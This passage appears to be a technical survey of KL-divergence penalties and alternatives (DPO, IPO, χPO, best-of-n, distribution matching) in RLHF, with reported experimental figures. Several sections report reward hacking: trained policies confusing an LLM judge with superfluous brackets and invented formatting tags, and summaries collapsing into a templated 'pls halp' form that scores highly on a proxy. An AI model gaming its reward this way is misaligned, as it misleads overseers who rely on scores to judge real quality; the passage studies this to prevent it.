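In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fresh samples for 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, used a program to check the answers, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

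With k1 in the loss, training should have behaved as if there were no penalty. Some Qwen runs did, but others became unstable, as did the Llama runs at every β except 0.1. The noise alone probably caused the instability. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

Of the stable versions, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, it raised Qwen's relative score by 6% on mathematics and by 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which Qwen had not trained on, compared with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. A further test at β = 0.1 used each estimate in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. These versions all beat k3 in the loss alone, including the one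 that used k3.

Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use unbiased gradients by default. The mathematics supports this, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret because the experiments matched the versions on β, not on how far the policy moved. A lower β gave better scores with either stable version, so a penalty that constrains the policy less will tend to give better scores. The models trained with k3 in the loss did stay closer to the reference model as measured by KL(π_ref, π), though this is the divergence that k3 in the loss reduces. Shah and colleagues say that their measurements don't explain the difference in performance.

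Tang and Munos instead plotted reward against KL(π, π_ref). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same MATH problems, and found that putting k3 in the loss gave a similar curve to using the correct gradient when β was 0.001. They suggest this is because the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. Putting k1 in the loss gave the least reward per nat of divergence.

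The difference became large in a second experiment, where the models started far apart. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. Including the effect on later tokens reduced it even faster. The choice of estimate therefore probably matters most in long runs that take the policy far from its starting point.

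Shah and colleagues also tested stale samples. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with three settings for how far the samples could lag behind the policy. With β = 0.005, training stayed stable when k1 was in the reward or k3 was in the loss. It became unstable when k1 was in the loss, when k3 was in the reward, or when there was no penalty. None of these penalties has an exactly correct gradient on stale samples, but since some runs were stable anyway, an approximate penalty can still be useful.

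### Clipping the estimate

Some programs also clip each response's log-ratio to between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme responses can't dominate a batch. Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse the effect of this clipping in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the sampling error grows in proportion to 1 + 2βτ, so a smaller τ gives a less noisy estimate of the objective. But clipping changes the objective by up to β times the average amount cut off, and more data does not remove this error.

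Balancing the two gives a rule for the share of responses to clip. With eight responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips about 13% of responses for 1,000 prompts and 4% for 10,000. For 16 prompts it sets τ to zero, which removes the penalty. The rule is weak guidance on how to train a model, because it minimises a worst-case bound on the error in measuring the objective, and the paper's main analysis includes no training experiments.

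Clipping also weakens the penalty where it is most needed, on responses that are very improbable under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and τ = 5, the penalty on a response can't exceed 0.5, so gibberish that gains 0.6 in reward still improves the objective.

### Which model to stay close to

The choice of reference model determines what the penalty preserves. Suppose a pretrained model answers a question directly once in a thousand samples and otherwise continues the text as if it were part of a web page. A policy that always answers directly has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from this model even if its answers are no better. If the reference model has had supervised fine-tuning and answers directly 95% of the time, the divergence is 0.05 nats. This is a good reason to use the supervised model when training an assistant, but the penalty then also preserves any faults and narrowness that supervised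 fine-tuning introduced.

In multi-stage training, the reference model can be the checkpoint from the previous stage. The penalty then protects what the model learned in that stage, but no longer limits the total distance from the pretrained model. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference model, so the reference follows the policy with a delay.

Another option is to reset the reference model periodically by replacing it with a copy of the current policy. As in Ψ-learning, each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). After k rounds, the policy is therefore proportional to

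π_ref × exp(kr/β)

This is also the optimum of a single round with coefficient β/k, so in theory resetting the reference model is only a slower way to weaken the penalty than lowering β. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same target distribution as one at β = 0.06.

### Resets in practice

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference model can do better than this. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large reward model in place of human judges, both to label the training comparisons and to score the final summaries. This gave them a fixed "true" reward to check the learned proxy against. In the main experiments they reset the reference model every 200 steps.

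| Share of summaries preferred to human-written ones | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference model | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models a lot. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β did as well as resets. After 1,200 steps, a run with β = 0.3 and resets had about the same proxy reward as a run with β = 0.06 and no resets, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. Gradually lowering β on a schedule that matched the resets also helped, but less.

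The formula describes only the optimum, so Ackermann and colleagues look for the explanation in how training reaches it. After each reset, the gradient first grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. At the same time, random changes to the policy's weights began to reduce the reward less, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. The policy had moved from a sharp peak of the proxy reward to a flatter one.

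They argue that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are more likely to be errors. Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer full marks only when it contains a particular arrangement of brackets. Removing a bracket loses the marks, although the answer's real quality hasn't changed. If true quality varies smoothly between similar answers, a proxy reward that jumps between them must be wrong about at least some of them. Continuing to train after the reward levels off gives the optimiser time to drift towards a flatter region, which the reset then makes the new reference point.

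The evidence that resets beat an ordinary KL penalty is mixed, however. Ackermann and colleagues tried three sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and resets beat the fixed reference model only at 0.5 billion parameters. At that size, 17.4% of responses were preferred to the reference responses with resets, and 16.9% with the fixed reference model. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 49.2% and 52.8%. The ordinary penalty in these experiments was the standard one from the TRL library, placed in the loss, and Tang and Munos list TRL among the projects affected by the gradient errors. The equivalence between resets and a lower β assumes a correct penalty on KL(π, π_ref), so some of the gap on summaries may come from those errors.

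### Penalising the gradient directly

If flatness is what helps, one can aim for it without a reference model. Gradient regularisation maximises

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient of the average reward)²

where γ sets the strength. To estimate the extra term, the program computes the gradient, nudges the weights a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again. The change between the two shows how to make the gradient smaller. In one setup this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

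This worked more consistently than resets. On AlpacaFarm it scored 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% at the three sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the scores measure how well each method matched that model's judgments, not human ones.

The theory behind this method assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. The method also does not protect against a reward that is wrong over a broad region. OpenAI's 2019 experiments probably had this kind of error, because the labelers preferred copied summaries and nearly any copied sentence would score well. A more general reason for caution, from Lambert, is that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in the literature and disappeared by the next generation of models.

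### Dropping the penalty

Other projects besides Open-Reasoner-Zero have trained on verifiable rewards without a KL penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO, an open-source training recipe from 2025, omits the penalty to let the model explore more and to save the memory used by a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the large models trained without it.

The usual argument is that such rewards are hard to exploit and that long runs need room to move away from the reference model. Shah and colleagues' results on fresh samples fit this argument. Lower values of β worked better on mathematics, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best with no penalty when trained to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs.

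Others keep the penalty for stability. Ackermann and colleagues give Kimi K2 as an example, and the Countdown runs show why it can help when samples are stale. DeepSeek-R1's published recipe also included the penalty, computed with the k3 estimator and added to the loss. Intermediate options include using a very small β and, in one proposal, waiving the penalty on the tokens where exploration matters most.

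The clearest evidence on when the penalty is needed comes from Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems. They trained the same models with two versions of the correctness reward. In one, a program compared the final answer with the correct answer. In the other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct graded the response after seeing the correct answer. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on test problems.

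| Reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the language-model judge, the larger model trained without a penalty ended up far worse than before training, and the KL penalty prevented this. Unpenalised models had learned to confuse the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Having a correct answer to check against therefore doesn't make a reward safe to optimise freely. The researchers did not tune β for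 these experiments and ran the larger model only once in each condition, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Even when the reward checks answers exactly, training can raise accuracy on easy problems while lowering it on hard ones. On MATH, with a rule-based reward and no KL penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved at every difficulty level for 250 steps. Over the next 750 steps, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest problems but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest problems rose to 16.2%. The experiment did not test whether using a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original would have prevented the decline.

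## Reaching the same target without reinforcement learning

Approaching the target distribution with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, because the program has to sample responses from the policy and score them throughout training. It also has to estimate a penalty whose gradient is easy to get wrong. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most widely used alternative, trains the policy on a fixed set of human comparisons, with a loss much like the one used to train a reward model.

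### From the target distribution to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the target distribution and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β log(π*(a) / π_ref(a)) − β log(π*(b) / π_ref(b)))

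This expresses human preferences in terms of two language models, with no separate reward. DPO puts the policy π in place of π* and fits it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. For each pair,

loss = −log sigmoid(β × gap)

gap = log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. Using it in place of an unrestricted reward function loses no generality, because one can always add a constant to the rewards for a prompt to make Z equal 1, and the reward is then exactly β log(π*/π_ref).

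Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and partway through training the policy gives them −38 and −41. The log-ratios are 2 and −3, so the gap between them is 5. At β = 0.1, the predicted probability of the human choice is sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. A gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight β × (1 − 0.62) = 0.038. This weight was 0.05 at the start, when the gap was zero, and it shrinks as the policy fits the pair better. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

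In this loss, β sets how far the log-ratios must move to fit a given preference, since there is no penalty term for it to multiply. If 60% of labelers prefer one response to another, the best-fitting gap between their log-ratios is log(1.5)/β, which is 0.4 nats at β = 1 and 4.1 nats at β = 0.1. A smaller β still lets the policy move further from the reference model, but the loss affects the policy only through the pairs in the dataset.

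### The original results

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward itself. The two methods have the same optimum, so this gap shows that the PPO runs had not reached it.

For Reddit summaries, the researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. People who compared the two directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had built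 their DPO model from, so they compared DPO with the best of 128 samples instead, and DPO did about as well or better.

The lead over PPO on summaries was modest and could depend on how well PPO was tuned. The more important finding was that a much simpler procedure could match PPO.

### What the loss leaves free

PPO uses the policy's own samples to estimate the KL divergence. If the policy starts to produce outputs that are unlikely under the pretrained model, they appear in the next batch and incur a penalty. DPO evaluates the policy only on the responses in its dataset, and its loss depends only on the difference in log-probability ratio (policy to pretrained model) between the preferred and rejected responses.

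Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses probability 0.1. One policy gives them 0.182 and 0.018 and leaves all other probabilities unchanged, so its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.08 nats. Another policy gives them 0.01 and 0.001 and puts the remaining 0.989 on a single string that the reference model produces once in a million samples, so its KL divergence is 13.6 nats. Under both policies, the two responses' log-probability ratios to the reference model differ by log 10 = 2.3, so DPO assigns both policies the same loss on this pair.

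Unlimited comparisons covering every possible response would remove this freedom. The gaps would determine all the log-ratios up to a constant, and the constant would follow because probabilities sum to one. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the probabilities of the rest depend on how the network generalises.

The mix of compared pairs can also affect DPO's result. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and a policy with one adjustable parameter, which is not enough to fit every preference. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the answers probabilities of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, for a true expected reward of 1.17. With 50 comparisons of one pair and five of each of the others, the probabilities became 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and the reward fell to 0.895.

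Near-certain preferences cause a separate problem. If a dataset has one label per pair, the recorded preference is always 100%, so widening the gap between the two responses' log-ratios always lowers the loss. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 for a gap of 10 nats and 0.007 for a gap of 50. No finite gap minimises the loss, so β affects how fast the log-ratios grow but does not limit them.

Training a reward model on the same labels also pushes its rewards apart. But the rewards are finite once training ends, and reinforcement learning then balances them against a separate KL penalty. In DPO the implicit reward is itself the log-ratio, so pushing the rewards apart also pushes the log-ratios apart. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the separate reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

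### IPO: a bounded reward

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises this probability minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can change the reference model's odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/β).

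As with DPO, the objective reduces to a loss on pairs:

loss = (gap − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, each comparison pulls the gap towards 5 nats in favour of the winner. If labelers disagree, some comparisons pull it towards −5, and the best fit is the average of these targets. The table shows the best-fitting gap when the dataset contains many labels for a single pair.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO gap (nats) | IPO gap (nats) |
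|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

IPO therefore has a different target distribution from DPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic test in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

A fixed margin can also be too small to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the margin is added to the reference model's log-ratio. If the reference model makes the rejected response e⁸ times as likely as the preferred one, a policy with a perfect IPO loss at β = 0.1 still makes it e³ (about 20) times as likely.

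IPO does not address responses outside the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the DPO and IPO losses both control the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not how far each probability drifts. The two policies with a gap of 2.3 nats also have the same IPO loss. In the three-answer example with unbalanced comparisons, IPO ranked the answers in the same wrong order as DPO.

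### χPO: a stronger penalty on rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty for training on a fixed dataset. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely enters the KL average as only 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence, up to constants, averages the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm, so the same response enters as 1,000.

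The ratio limits how much errors in a learned reward can affect the policy. If the reward has a typical error of ε on the reference model's responses, its average error on the policy's responses is at most about ε × √(1 + χ²). A small KL divergence does not guarantee this, because the policy can still shift towards a few rare responses on which the reward is badly wrong.

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with

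π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

It also clips the resulting difference between the two responses. The first term corresponds to a χ² penalty and the second to the usual KL penalty. The derivation needs the KL penalty to keep every response's probability above zero. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under both penalties makes no response more than 11 times as likely as the reference model does. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times.

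Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers. The reference model usually gives a safe answer with reward 0.5 or a poor one with reward 0. It also has two rare answers, one excellent and one bad. In ten comparisons there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears. The data then can't show which is excellent, and the learner may guess wrong. These are the resulting policies at β = 0.1:

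| Policy | Safe (0.5) | Poor (0) | Excellent (1) | Bad (0) | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

DPO moves almost all the probability to an answer that appears in no comparison. It lowers the probability of both answers in the dataset, including the preferred one, as several groups have observed when training real models. A larger β raises DPO's reward to about 0.34, while χPO reaches at most about 0.37, so the gap is small here with good tuning. The gap matters more with more data and rarer answers. Even with the best β for each method, DPO catches up with the safe answer exponentially more slowly than χPO.

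In their main theorem, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover adequately. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average of π/π_ref for the policy π being matched. For DPO, the corresponding quantity depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent the optimum, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They also prove that no offline algorithm can have this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which can be circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A).

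They tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard setting (β = 0.05 and one pass), the methods are indistinguishable. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since at the same β its policy stayed much closer to the reference model.

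### Old pairs or fresh ones

DPO and IPO can also train on pairs of responses generated during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss is applied to the best and worst. Like PPO, this requires a reward model and computation for sampling, but it doesn't require PPO's estimate of future reward.

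*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared online and offline training, using the IPO loss for both. The offline policies trained on human comparisons from four public datasets, while the online policies trained on their own responses, judged by a preference model. A separate "golden" preference model scored the results in place of people.

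At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The differences were larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and open-ended chat. The researchers pooled offline runs over many settings but used one fixed setting online, so tuning does not explain the online advantage.

The result is surprising because the online method had no additional human information. Its preference model learned from the same comparisons that the offline policies trained on directly. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including more varied responses, better responses and larger policies, and found none of them convincing. Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but worse at writing responses. Offline training improved when its data came from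 a model close to the starting policy. This fits with the weakness of losses on fixed pairs, which provide little information about responses unlike those in the dataset.

DPO still has problems when it uses fresh samples. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two policies whose DPO losses on fully online data are 0.51 and 0.78, and the policy with the lower loss has the worse win rate. The loss treats the policy's log-ratios as a model of human preferences, which is correct only at the optimum.

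Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of the online advantage to the separate preference model. Zhang's method stays offline but trains the policy on the preference model's probabilities instead of hard labels. This also addresses the problem of unlimited gaps. If the preference model gives a probability of 0.8 where the hard label is 1, the DPO loss is minimized at a finite gap, about 14 nats at β = 0.1.

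Online training has a clearer advantage when it can query the true score. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) fine-tuned a protein structure model with a limited number of these queries. For one protein, online and offline DPO performed about equally with 100 queries. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.71 out of 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. An image model in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) also did better on all five measures with online pairs.

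Offline training remains attractive when each sample is costly. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent on about 21,000 preference pairs to avoid the expense of online reinforcement learning. A supervised version of the same agent generated the pairs, so they were close to the policy's own outputs at least at the start of training.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n does not train the policy. It samples n responses to a prompt from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. This procedure is itself a policy, and its KL divergence from the reference model depends almost entirely on n.

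To derive it, describe each response by its rank u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. If no single response has appreciable probability and there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the best draw has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n

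The last step holds because log u averages −1/n over the best draws. The result is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, whatever the length of the response.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is in general an upper bound. If the reference model gives no response a probability above δ, the true value is lower by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and responses no more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The error can be large for short answers. If the reference model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" has the higher reward, best-of-n approaches always saying "yes" as n grows. Its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

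Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n responses beats a single response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. A win here means a higher score on the reward used for selection, not that people preferred the response.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so its distribution differs from the target distribution. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. Best-of-16 returns C 56% of the time, with an expected reward of 2.12 and a KL divergence of 1.58 nats. The target distribution at the same KL divergence has an expected reward of 2.28. When Beirami and colleagues measured win rate instead of raw reward, best-of-n came very close to the optimal trade-off.

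Under best-of-n sampling, no response can become more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model. This puts a hard limit on drift that PPO and DPO lack, but every answer requires n generations and n reward scores, and each additional nat of KL divergence multiplies n by about 2.7. Reaching 10 nats, the budget in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiments, would take about 60,000 samples per answer.

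One way to save computation is to keep sampling until a response passes a reward threshold. If 16% of responses pass, this takes 6.3 draws on average and gives a win rate of 92% at a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. That is far fewer draws than best-of-16 needs, and the result is only slightly worse. Another way is to train the model on its own best samples, as Meta did with Llama 2, which moves the extra computation from every later answer to training.

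### Distribution matching

Distribution matching, the approach behind generative distributional control, minimises KL(π*, π), whereas PPO minimises KL(π, π*). Distribution matching therefore heavily penalises a policy for omitting any of the target's outputs. Both directions have the same optimum if the policy can represent the target exactly. They lead to different policies if it can't, or if training stops early.

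Sampling from the target is usually infeasible, so the algorithm samples from the policy and corrects with weights. Each sampled output gets the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / π(y)

and training raises its log-probability in proportion. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the weights at the start are 1 for A, 2.7 for B and 20.1 for C. All are positive, so every sampled answer gets a push upwards, and A becomes less likely only because C gets a stronger push. This makes the updates noisy.

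*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) reduces the noise by subtracting a baseline from the weights, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. The baseline is Z, because the average weight equals Z for any policy. In the example, Z is 2.38 and the weights become −1.4, 0.3 and 17.7. Once the policy matches the target, every weight is zero and the updates stop.

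They tested the method on GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. In six tasks, every output had to meet a condition, such as having positive sentiment or containing the word "amazing", which appeared in about one in 10,000 samples from the original model. They wanted to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses the distribution it learned in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning without a penalty soon satisfied the conditions, but it moved far from the original model and its outputs became repetitive. A KL penalty in the style of Ziegler and colleagues limited the drift, but diversity still fell and training was very unstable. Distribution matching stayed closer to the original model and kept its outputs varied. Adding the baseline improved it further and made small batches usable. With 256 samples per batch, distribution matching with the baseline took 1 million samples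 to get "amazing" into half of its outputs, and without the baseline it never reached that level.

This is good evidence that the method preserves more of the original distribution, but not that the direction of the KL divergence is responsible, since the methods also had different targets. Distribution matching targeted the original model restricted to outputs that satisfy the condition, whereas the KL-penalised objective leaves some probability on other outputs at any positive β. Korbak and colleagues measured forgetting by the divergence from the original model and the repetitiveness of the samples, and did not test whether the model had kept its skills.

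Distribution matching can also pursue goals that no reward for individual outputs expresses directly. In one of the other four tasks, the model wrote biographies, and half of them had to mention a woman. This proportion applies to the biographies as a group, so the researchers specified it and solved for a target distribution that met it while staying as close as possible to the original model.

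## How far the model can move before true quality falls

When a model is optimised against a proxy reward, its outputs usually improve at first, then level off, and eventually get worse while the proxy reward still rises. This last stage, called over-optimisation, would not occur with a perfect reward. Several studies have tried to find how far, in nats of KL divergence, a policy can move from the reference model before over-optimisation begins, and whether the KL penalty delays it.

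### The curve that people drew

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using PPO with different KL coefficients. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers' preference for them fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

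The policy that reached about 250 nats used much the same template for its summaries. Those for posts about a broken fridge, a roommate collecting rent and an employee watching Netflix all included a complaint about someone's stubbornness "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp".

The useful range was far below this. Three policies trained against the same reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. Halving β multiplied the divergence by five, close to the factor of four expected from the target distribution if rewards are normally distributed. The final models, trained against a later reward model with β = 0.05, ended at 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion).

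Over-optimisation also happens with rewards that aren't learned. The same researchers used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than with their reward models, and at a much lower level.

### A reward model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgments to trace many such curves is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and they treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept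 the rest for testing.

They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. They normalised the gold reward to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one on the starting policy. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested its effect.

Selecting answers with a weak proxy can lower their true quality. In one example, a proxy with only 12 million parameters scored answers to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Results for individual prompts are erratic, and best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes that had the highest proxy and gold scores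 of the three. Averages over many prompts are much smoother.

### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and found that these formulas fit the average gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and have different values in the two formulas. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at the start, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

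Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

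For example, suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.1 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at d = 3, a KL divergence of 9 nats, at 0.9 standard deviations above its starting level. It returns to that level at d = 6, or 36 nats. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 7.4, or 55 nats, at 1.5 standard deviations above its starting level, and returns to that level at about 400 nats. For any values of α and β, the gold reward returns to its starting level at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

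The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward well up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning law is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, though it eventually rose roughly in proportion to d.

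### Why the gold reward turns down

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold reward rises by only a fraction of the rise in the proxy:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, so the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to the policy leaving the region covered by the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to favour length even when answers are far too long. Independent noise can also erase the gain if it has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

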